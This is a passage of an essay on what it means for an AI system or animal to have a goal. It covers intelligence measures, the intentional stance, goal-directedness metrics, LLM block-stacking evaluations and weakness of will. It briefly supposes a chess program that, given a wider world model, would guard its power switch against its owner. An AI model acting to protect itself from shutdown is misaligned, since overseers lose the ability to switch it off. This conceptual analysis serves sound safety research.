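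These difficulties matter for measuring intelligence, but efficiency has little to do with having a goal. A mouse that takes an hour to find the cheese may want it just as much as one that takes a minute.

### Success across many environments

Yudkowsky explains "cross-domain" with bees, which build hives but not dams, and beavers, which build dams but not hives. A human who watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans aren't fully general either, since they are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs.

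Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made breadth the core of a formal definition. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, even if that behaviour is partly random. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. An agent's score is

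intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Earning 1% of the possible reward in a 10-bit environment adds about ten times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in a 20-bit environment.

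Deep Blue therefore gets a very low score. It does extremely well at chess, but chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything simpler. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. This agent takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

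Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that their original definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

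More important for the question about goals, the definition assumes that the agent has one. The environment determines what earns a reward, and Legg and Hutter stipulate that the agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible. Their formula applies to anything that produces outputs, including a program that only prints the digits of a number. Even this program scores above zero, though it has no goal, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. A low score is equally weak evidence that a system has no goal. Deep Blue would score low because it would fail in most environments, but it could still be aiming to win at chess.

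### Breadth without foresight

A system can be broad without predicting anything, or predict well within a very narrow field. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Steers one kind of situation | Steers many unlike kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the results of its actions | A chess program | A human |
| Does not predict them | An ordinary thermostat | Natural selection |

Natural selection can act on anything that affects how many offspring an organism leaves, including its bones, camouflage and courtship. This makes it a very broad optimiser, but nothing in the process represents a wing before some animal has the beginnings of one.

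In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes an even purer case that he once imagined for a science-fiction story. It was a physical effect, with no mind or evolution behind it, that narrowly constrained which outcomes were possible. If a certain event had to happen, so did whatever had to come before it. Such an effect could steer events in any domain without predicting them.

Foresight helps an agent to succeed broadly. In one of Legg and Hutter's simple environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns more than five times as much as it would by resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident. But natural selection can succeed broadly without foresight if it has enough time and material, and on the optimisation-based account it still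 has no goal. The chess program is a harder case for that account, because it has foresight but succeeds only at chess.

### The board and the power switch

A typical chess program searches a model that represents which piece is on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as whether castling is still allowed. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, the program finds another. Within the game, it does everything the optimisation-based account requires.

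Now suppose the program has two promising moves. The first gives it a 0.95 chance of winning, but the win would take another 40 moves. The second gives it a 0.9 chance of winning within 10 moves. The owner always switches the computer off after 20 moves. A program that judges moves only by the chance of winning will choose the first move, be switched off before it can finish, and make the same choice the next day. If its model included the owner's habit, it would rate the first move at 0 and choose the second.

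The ordinary program's model doesn't represent whether the power is on, so the program can't prefer being on to being off or choose a move for that reason. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, which examined hundreds of millions of moves per second. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it.

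*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a trained chess program isn't trying to win, because it doesn't object to its opponent's illegal moves, cheat, lure weaker players into mistakes, or look for more games. It also doesn't know that successive positions belong to the same game, and it gets no reward for winning after training.

Several of these observations are weak evidence against the program having a goal. Someone who wants to win tonight's game may not want to play another. A player who takes over an unfinished game can try to win it without having seen the earlier moves. The program may ignore a weak player's likely mistakes because its model assumes strong opponents. The end of training doesn't rule out a goal, since people often keep a goal long after anyone has stopped rewarding them for pursuing it.

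The post's best argument is that training on legal moves can't determine the program's goal beyond the board. Many utility functions lead to the same legal moves but differ on everything else, such as whether to cheat or protect the power supply. So "trying to win" describes the program well during a game, but nothing in its training made that description true of its behaviour in the wider world.

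The post responds to *The Problem*, in which MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, treats solving problems over a long time horizon as essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. A MIRI staff member replied that the post confuses having a goal with being general. On this view, chess programs pursue a goal but are safe because they can do so little. There are only 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs of different starting and finishing squares, so someone could list every possible move in advance and check that none is dangerous.

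### A whole goal or part of one

If the staff member is right, the program has a goal in the full sense, but the goal covers only chess. One could also hold that only cross-domain optimisers have goals about the world, or that goals vary in breadth by degree.

The case for saying the program has a full goal is that its predictions and its ranking of outcomes explain its moves. If a programmer reverses the ranking, the program will use the same knowledge of chess to lose as quickly as it can. Its failure to take the power switch into account doesn't count against this, because the program is only missing a means of winning. Similarly, a mouse that has never learned to press a lever for cheese is missing a means of getting cheese but still wants it.

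It is more plausible to deny that the program has a goal about the world. The program ranks chess positions, and the same position can occur on a wooden board, on a screen or in two places at once. If an operator types in moves from an invented game while the real board stands untouched, the program will play on as before, and nothing in it favours the real board over the invented game. Its goal seems to be to win whatever game it is given, rather than to get certain pieces of wood onto certain squares.

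But the program lacks a connection to the relevant part of the world, not breadth. The preheating thermostat is even narrower, yet its prediction concerns the temperature of a particular room because its sensor and heater connect it to that room. A planner could also be highly versatile inside a simulation and have no goals about anything outside it. A model's connection to part of the world ties a goal to that part, and a narrow model can have this connection.

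Breadth comes in degrees. Many chess programs also track the time left on their clocks and move faster when it runs short. A program could be extended to track its power switch, then its owner's habits, then the price of electricity. Each addition would let it deal with more obstacles, but its goal would still be to win. So these additions extend what the program can do to achieve its goal, without turning a partial goal into a complete one.

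*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends using degrees differently, by asking how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent instead of debating whether AI systems will be agents. This is useful advice for predicting a system whose workings are unknown. But we know how the chess program works, so we can say more definitely that it has the goal of winning and no preferences about anything its model leaves out.

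### What a crude model's goal is about

This answer works for chess because the program's model captures the rules exactly, so there is no doubt about what counts as a win, even though the model omits the table and the room. The blue-shooting robot's goal is less clear. It ranks outcomes by the number of blue cells in a grid, but the world contains no such cells, so its goal could be about blue objects, blue light, or the image in its own camera.

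These coincide in ordinary conditions, so the robot's behaviour can't settle which of them it is after. Suppose an engineer gives it a new action, closing a shutter over its camera. If the new model predicts that every cell will then stop being blue, the robot has reason to close the shutter and leave the objects alone. If the model predicts that the cells will stay blue behind the shutter, the robot has reason to keep shooting. Either extension would fit the original model, which doesn't distinguish between how things are and how they look, so there is probably no fact about which of the two the original robot wanted.

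People have crude models too. An Elizabethan looking for gold knew nothing about atoms and could have mistaken pyrite, a yellow mineral, for gold. But he would have thrown the pyrite away once an assayer told him what it was, because he already accepted that something could look like gold without being gold. He was badly informed, but his goal was still to find that particular metal, even though he couldn't have said what made it that metal. The robot doesn't distinguish between how something looks and what it is, and it has no expert to defer to, so its goal remains indeterminate.

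A reader of *Optimization* objected that some optimisers work with a fixed ontology, the set of kinds of things they recognise, while others revise theirs. Yudkowsky replied that an optimiser with a better ontology is mostly finding new routes to the same ends. Engineers who drill for geothermal energy want lit homes, just as candle-makers did, but they use parts of nature the candle-makers didn't know about. He allows one exception, when the new ontology requires restating the goal itself. While "lit homes" needs little restating, the robot's goal of "no blue cells" needs a lot, and the old goal doesn't determine how to restate it.

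### Strength without breadth

How much an agent can do is separate from how much it wants. A small child may want everyone in the world to be happy but be able to do almost nothing about it. Conversely, a grandmaster who wants only to win tonight's game can train for it, hire a coach, bribe the opponent or repair the lights in the hall. An agent may also have a skill without the matching goal. *Chess bots do not have goals* predicts that a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without acquiring any desire to win.

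Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* describes optimisation that may be arbitrarily strong but acts on only part of the state space. For example, an optimiser facing a panel of 30 switches might always put the same ten into the right positions and leave the other 20 alone. Its target contains one in 2^10 of all the arrangements, so it scores 10 bits. Another optimiser could also score 10 bits by restricting all 30 switches to an equally small set of arrangements, so the score doesn't show how much of the panel an optimiser affects.

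Dovetail compares strong but limited optimisation with electricity. The current in a cable could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand cables well enough to know that it will stay inside. Dovetail hypothesises that people could build very powerful optimisers safely if they learned to confine them in a similar way, and speculates that systems theory could supply the necessary understanding.

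A narrow goal doesn't confine an optimiser to a narrow domain. A chess grandmaster's goal is as narrow as a chess program's, but the grandmaster has reason to act all over the city, because events there affect the game. The program acts only on the board because its model contains nothing else and it can output only moves. If it had a robotic arm and a model of the room, it would have reason to guard its power switch, even with the same goal.

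Some limits may also be temporary. Dovetail mentions metastability, in which a system stays in one state for a long time, often an extremely long time, although another state is more stable. Very pure water, for example, can remain liquid below its freezing point until something causes a crystal to form. An optimiser that stays within its domain only because it has not yet modelled anything outside could be metastable in the same way, and years of narrow behaviour would then be poor evidence that it will stay narrow.

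## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

People who know nothing about a mouse's brain still say that it wants cheese, because this description predicts where the mouse will go. On one version of the optimisation-based account, such predictive success is all there is to having a goal. A system has goal G if the hypothesis that it optimises for G predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. This version doesn't require a world model, so its defenders don't have to define one. They still have to explain what makes one description better than another.

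### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics, for example to predict how a rock will slide down a slope. From the design stance, one assumes the thing will work as its makers intended. Someone who clicks "save" expects the computer to store the file and ignores what happens in its circuits. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

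*Grokking the Intentional Stance* sets out Daniel Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs and desires. We attribute to a system the beliefs that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. If people in a pub are discussing AI while a television shows football, those who care only about football will probably learn the score and miss the argument. We attribute to humans the desires that nearly all humans have, such as for food and comfort. We start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then lower that standard as the evidence requires.

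Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says that only someone who adopts this strategy can discern it, and that only the strategy's success can confirm it. On his view, there is no further fact inside a system about whether it is really an agent. How well the strategy works for a given observer on a given system is still objective.

One can take the intentional stance towards anything, even a thrown stone, by saying that it wants to reach the ground. But Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that this goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola instead of some other path. Newton's laws do explain it, so the goal adds nothing to the explanation.

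### The length of the message

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses message length to test his requirement that a goal should make events easier to describe. The whole message describing what happened must be shorter when it includes the goal and the system's power than when it leaves them out.

Suppose a mouse runs through a maze once a day for 20 days. It passes four two-way forks on each run, so recording its route takes 4 bits a day, or 80 bits in total. An experimenter moves the cheese at random among the maze's 16 ends, and the reader of the record already knows where the cheese was each day. If "the mouse goes to the cheese" takes 15 bits to state and is always true, those 15 bits can replace the 80. If the mouse goes wrong on two days, the record must also include which days and where it ended up, at about 8 bits per mistake. The total is then about 31 bits, so attributing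 the goal still shortens the record.

A description in terms of a goal must also be shorter than other descriptions of the same behaviour. If the coin lands heads thirty times in a row, listing the tosses takes 30 bits. "The coin wants to land heads and always succeeds" might take 15, but "always heads" might take only 5. Likewise, if the cheese never moves, "left, right, right, left, every day" is shorter than a statement about what the mouse wants. Goals give the better description mainly when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps, as in the game against Deep Blue.

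An observer who doesn't know what a mind wants has to use some of the evidence to establish that the mind is an optimiser at all, some to identify its target, and some to estimate its power. The hypothesis that the mind is an optimiser is justified only if it then predicts enough of the remaining evidence to make up for the evidence already used.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Without a penalty for complexity, the account would be trivial, because every system perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions it took and 0 to every other sequence. This is true even of a stone or a mouse wandering at random. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah presses this objection in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, where he denies that fitting some utility function is enough for the kind of goal-directedness that matters to AI safety.

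Shah thinks a goal should predict what a system will do in new circumstances. He compares two players of noughts and crosses, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks it up in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first player adapts, while the second now loses to almost anyone, so "trying to win" predicts only the first player's behaviour. Shah suggests that following the table, which the second player does throughout, may be too strange and complicated to count as a goal.

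Counting simplicity rules out the table, because a goal that copies out the table is as long as the table. It doesn't rule out Shah's other example, an agent that picks actions whose names start with the letter A. That description is very short and also predicts what the agent does in new situations. Shah still doesn't regard it as a goal, and he admits that he has no theory of what excludes it. One reader suggested that a goal must not depend on how the agent's options are labelled. This seems right, since a goal concerns outcomes, and an action has the same outcome whatever its name. But then a short and accurate description must also be about outcomes to count as a goal.

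### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of descriptions. A device maps its inputs directly to actions. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. Each family starts with a probability of one half. If the device family gives the observed behaviour a probability of D, and the agent family gives it a probability of A, then

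probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

D and A are weighted averages over all the members of a family. If a family has a vast number of members and only a few fit the behaviour, those few raise its average very little, so the calculation penalises complexity.

In their tests, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table converts the results into bits, so each number is the length of the message needed to describe the path using a given family.

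| What the triangle does | Described as a device | Described as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 bits | 54 bits | Device |
| Follows the walls | 29 bits | 66 bits | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 bits | 16 bits | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 bits | 104 bits | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 bits | 208 bits | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

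For the direct path, a difference of about 10 bits makes an agent more than 900 times as probable as a device. The random path shows a weakness in the calculation. A plain record of 100 moves with four options each takes 200 bits, and neither description is shorter. The triangle still counts as a probable device, because agent and device are the only possibilities in the calculation.

On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If the observer considers only agents with fixed goals, the agent description needs 133 bits and the device description is shorter, at 93. If the observer also considers agents that can change their goals, the agent description needs only 44 bits and is much the shorter of the two. The path is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought to include.

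A more general version would include every description expressible as a computer program and give shorter programs more weight. But a program for a device can contain a planner and a utility function, so the device family can imitate any agent by adding a fixed length of code, and that length limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising computing time. The penalty would then apply to planning by devices but not to planning by agents, and everything might look like an agent, so they suggest counting the length of each goal twice to compensate. This may be sensible, but it is the observer's choice and isn't required by anything about the system.

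Orseau and colleagues also explain why the thermostat is a borderline case. Its mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as its goal description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". A mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The network plays well even without searching ahead. So on the predictive account it can have a goal whether or not it predicts the results of its moves, which conflicts with the account that requires a world model.

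### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Each side is equally likely. To calculate the score, one proceeds as follows:

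1. Choose the variables and draw a graph of what affects what. Here they are the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Propose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This is the "maximum entropy" part, and it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.
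4. Pick the level of success that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
5. Subtract the result of guessing at random.

In a single decision, the most random behaviour gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility. The number β represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the better one. The score for a single decision is the highest value, over all choices of β, of

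average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions)]

For this mouse the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69. Moving towards the cheese then gets a weight of 2 and moving away a weight of ½, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

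Now suppose that the mouse moves towards the cheese only 20% of the time, which is worse than chance. The best β is then −ln 2 and the score is again 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, as much as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They also offer a signed version, in which the score is negative when a system does worse than chance, so these two mice would get −0.19 and −0.69.

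Neither version determines what the mouse wants. A mouse that runs from cheese may dislike it, or may want it and be badly confused about directions. This is a simple case of the reversed-goal problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality problem by recommending utility functions that depend only on variables outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every system that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score. A language model would then seem perfectly directed at producing whatever text it produces. But if the investigator leaves out the variable the system is really steering, the score may be misleadingly low.

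Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, deal with triviality differently. They compare how likely a policy is to result from two procedures. One picks a policy at random, while the other generates a reward function that rewards only a few states and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. The more likely a policy is under the second procedure relative to the first, the more goal-directed they rate it. An arbitrary policy scores low because few such reward functions would lead to it.

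### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise the mouse example. They imagine a grid with no cheese, where no strategy for getting cheese is better than any other, so random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They object that any agent would count as directed at anything it cannot influence.

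MacDermott and colleagues already cover this case. They prove that the score is 0 whenever the system's decisions can't affect the utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it chooses uniformly at random, which predicts behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours remain equally directed at the cheese. It seems better to follow MacDermott and colleagues and read a score of 0 as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, which need not mean that the system isn't goal-directed.

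The measure also does not count a mouse's search for cheese as goal-directed when somebody has removed the cheese, which is the problem of the missing goal-object again. If the cheese is there on only half of the days, the score of the mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time drops from 0.19 to about 0.10, although the mouse presumably wants cheese as much as before.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move. The same proof gives the stone a score of 0, and they accept that this may settle the case. Finally, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They are unsure whether the proof applies here, because the mouse's moves do lead to different states. But the proof depends only on every policy having the same expected utility, so the score depends on how the utility function is specified. If only ending up in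 the hole counts, the score is again 0. If arriving sooner is worth more, the moves differ in value and the score can be positive.

### How finely to specify a goal

The objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or only to secure it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Where two such goals always lead to the same behaviour, they predict it equally well. An experimenter can tell some goals apart, for instance by swapping one cheese for another, but can't test every distinction.

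A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the problem more serious. If a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome, provided we consider every utility function over each. So a system that counts as directed at the state of the world next week must also count as directed at the state of the world tomorrow. Comparing the scores can't show which is the end and which is only a means.

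An experiment in the same paper has a similar result. An agent starts at one end of the top row of a small grid and has to reach the other end, while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff between them. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares. For a single goal square, the policy scored 37.8 relative to its actual goal. For four squares, it scored only 18.9, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of optimisation. But when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the four-square policy, the score rose to about 35.

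When a policy that is optimal for a wide set of goal squares heads for the nearest ones, a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its behaviour better. Anyone who accepted this best-fitting goal would be mistaken about what the policy was optimal for. The mistake would matter if something blocked the nearest squares, because a planner with the wider goal would go to the remaining squares.

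Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the measure only works on graphs without loops. Methods for such cases exist, but they quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

### Ability and the use made of it

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may score low although it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

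goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model could average 17 cm by using its abilities fully, but averages 16.5 cm. Its score is its improvement over chance divided by the improvement it could have made, which is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. If it averaged 14.5 cm, it would score −0.25, which is worse than chance. A model that measures the blocks badly can still score 1 if it uses the abilities it has fully. For the stone, both differences are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

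The model isn't given the heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each measurement is typically off by 10% of the height. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. Three further tasks required the models to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build such towers despite random disturbances, and to do all this without being given the heights.

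Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and each task was run 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

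Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap. The length of the conversation can't fully explain the gap. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task by themselves.

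The scores measure goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, so a model that takes too few measurements could be pursuing brevity effectively. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, and differences in how strongly the models favour short answers could produce the same ranking. These models are also several generations old, so their scores are no guide to newer ones.

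### Judging an agent by its own map

Systems also fail because they are mistaken about their surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, examines this by testing a model's behaviour and analysing its internals. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open spaces to mazes.

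The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid had a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction.

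They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. For grids of 11 by 11, the best probe identified about 76% of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but often not exactly on them. The researchers worked out the best moves on these decoded maps and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, so more than half of the mistakes could come from a wrong map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

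This weakly supports the idea that the model acts on an internal map. Averaged over the grid sizes, the real grid predicted about 87% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. There are only four possible moves, so a blurred map will also make some mistakes look sensible by chance. When the researchers altered the internal activity to shift the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once and at particular points in the text. Altering single layers at the points where the probes could read the map had no effect. The researchers conclude that a causal link between the map and the behaviour has not yet been shown.

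### A fact about the system or about the description

Several results support Rajcic and Søgaard's view that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system. A device counted as an agent once agents were allowed to switch goals, and the mouse's goal-directedness score depends on which variables the investigator includes. Rajcic and Søgaard add that several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

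A relation can still be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both of them, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, once someone has specified the utility function, the variables and the situations, the mouse's score of 0.19 depends only on what the mouse does. Dennett holds a similar view. A Martian who could predict people from physics alone might not need to treat them as agents, but people's behaviour would still contain the patterns that make the intentional stance work. On this view, people wouldn't stop having goals if a mind powerful enough to make such predictions appeared.

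Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained other networks to tell from the weights which task each had learned. These other networks did no better than chance. This seems weak evidence about goals, because the small networks only sorted points into classes and didn't steer anything. But it illustrates that the same ability can be built in many different ways, so a method that finds a goal inside one system may fail on another.

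Shah's objection to relying on prediction alone is more serious. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he points out that a description's success so far doesn't explain why it should work in new circumstances. Explaining that requires further knowledge, such as how the system works or how similar systems generalise. The post's author agreed, and added that one could require the description to keep working in new situations. The two noughts-and-crosses players would pass the same tests until the rules changed, but it was already true, whatever anyone had observed, that one would adapt and the other would not.

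Another reader of the same post described a metal ball that someone moves with a magnet. The goal belongs to the person, although the ball may look like an agent and "it wants to reach the far corner" may predict its path very well, even when obstacles are put in its way. If the person puts the magnet down, the ball stays where it is, but the person can still pursue the same goal with another ball.

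## Having a goal and reliably acting against it

The smoker who wants to quit and buys another packet is a problem for any account that explains goals through optimisation. Her case suggests a short argument:

1. If having goal G consists in optimising for G, nobody can have G and reliably make G less likely.
2. Some people have G and reliably make G less likely.
3. So having G does not consist in optimising for G.

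Premise 1 seems to follow from the idea that optimising for an outcome makes it more likely. The word "reliably" matters because even a good optimiser can fail once through bad luck.

To an observer who goes by Yudkowsky's score, an agent that always gets the outcome it wants least would look very good at getting that outcome. Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes with equal weight, and an agent always ends up with the one it ranks last. It scores 0 bits every time, while picking blindly averages about 1.4. If we reverse the ranking, the same record scores 10 bits, the highest score possible.

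Chance would produce the worst of 1,024 outcomes ten times in a row only about once in 10^30 attempts. Such a record must therefore have a systematic cause, but the cause can vary.

| Agent | What it wants | What it reliably brings about | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller with a mirror-image map | To reach the station | She walks away from it | A false model |
| A parent with a crying baby | A full night's sleep | Broken nights | A stronger competing goal |
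| A smoker | To quit | She keeps smoking | Weakness of will |
| Someone with insomnia | To fall asleep | She lies awake | The effort keeps her awake |
| A thermostat with crossed wires | A room at 20°C, if it wants anything | The room drifts away from 20°C | A reversed output |

### A map printed in reverse

The traveller wants to reach a station one kilometre to the east, but her map is mirrored and shows it one kilometre to the west. She plans the shortest route, follows it without a mistake and ends up two kilometres from the station.

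On a purely behavioural account, her goal is to get away from the station. Every street she took led her farther away, and if roadworks had blocked one of them, she would have found another way west. The signed version of the maximum entropy measure would give her a negative score for the goal of reaching the station. On a model-based account, her goal depends on how she chose her route. Her map showed it as the best way to the station, and with a correct map she would have walked east while wanting the same thing.

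The model-based account therefore rejects premise 1. This requires "optimising for G" to mean choosing what the model predicts will lead to G, even if that prediction is wrong. If "steering towards G" implied getting closer to G, the account would be wrong about the traveller too.

The traveller would probably notice her mistake within minutes, but some false models last much longer. For centuries, European doctors bled patients who had fevers. Bleeding probably hastened many deaths, but other patients recovered anyway, and their doctors credited the treatment. These doctors still had the goal of curing their patients.

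Someone who relies on behaviour can allow for such mistakes by ascribing beliefs as well as goals, as in Dennett's intentional stance. But as with the mouse that runs from cheese, we can't tell from the route alone whether the traveller is avoiding the station or is wrong about where it is. We need other evidence, such as what she says or what is on her map.

### Competing goals and self-defeating efforts

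A parent wants to sleep but gets up every time the baby cries. This isn't irrational, because the parent cares more about the baby than about sleep. This behaviour scores well on a ranking that counts both the baby and sleep, but badly on one that counts only hours of sleep. Sleep is still one of the parent's goals, though. If a grandparent offers to take the night shift, the parent will accept and go to bed.

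An optimisation-based account can allow an agent to have a goal and reliably act against it if having a goal only requires the agent to rank outcomes that achieve it higher when everything else is equal. Premise 1 is then false for any goal that is regularly outweighed by a more important one.

The psychologist Agnes Moors thinks that many smokers resemble this parent. In the Brains Blog discussion *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, she argues that smoking may serve a goal that the smoker values more than health or finds easier to achieve, such as relief from stress, company or a sense of independence. Probabilities matter too. A cigarette will almost certainly calm the smoker now, while refusing it will do little for her health if she is going to smoke thousands of others anyway, and she can make the same calculation before each one.

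This explanation is useful but easy to apply too freely, because one can suppose a hidden goal behind any behaviour, just as one can always find an ordering that puts what happened at the top. It therefore needs independent evidence, and Moors points to experiments that satisfy the suspected goal in some other way. A smoker might, for example, get the same stress relief without cigarettes. Moors's explanation gains support if she then stops smoking, but if she continues, stress relief was probably not her goal.

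Trying to fall asleep raises a different problem. Suppose someone has an exam in the morning. If she didn't care about sleeping, she would have a 0.9 chance of being asleep by midnight. Because she cares, she is tense, and lying still and trying hard gives her only a 0.3 chance. Reading a dull book would give her a 0.6 chance, so she reads.

What she is doing now makes sleep more likely than anything else she could do would, but sleep is still less likely than if she had never had the goal. The phrase "than it would otherwise be" can refer to either comparison. An optimisation-based account needs only the first, because she chooses among actions and can't choose to stop caring about sleep. On that comparison, she is optimising for sleep even though her goal keeps her awake.

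If she strains to fall asleep because she thinks effort helps, she has a false model, like the traveller. But she may know that straining keeps her awake and find herself doing it anyway. Then her knowledge isn't controlling what she does, and her case is closer to the smoker's.

### Davidson's puzzle

The smoker may have an accurate model. She knows that she will smoke the packet if she buys it, and she thinks it would be better to walk past the shop, but she goes in anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and usually define it as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

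In 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained why such actions seem impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the two principles behind his puzzle:

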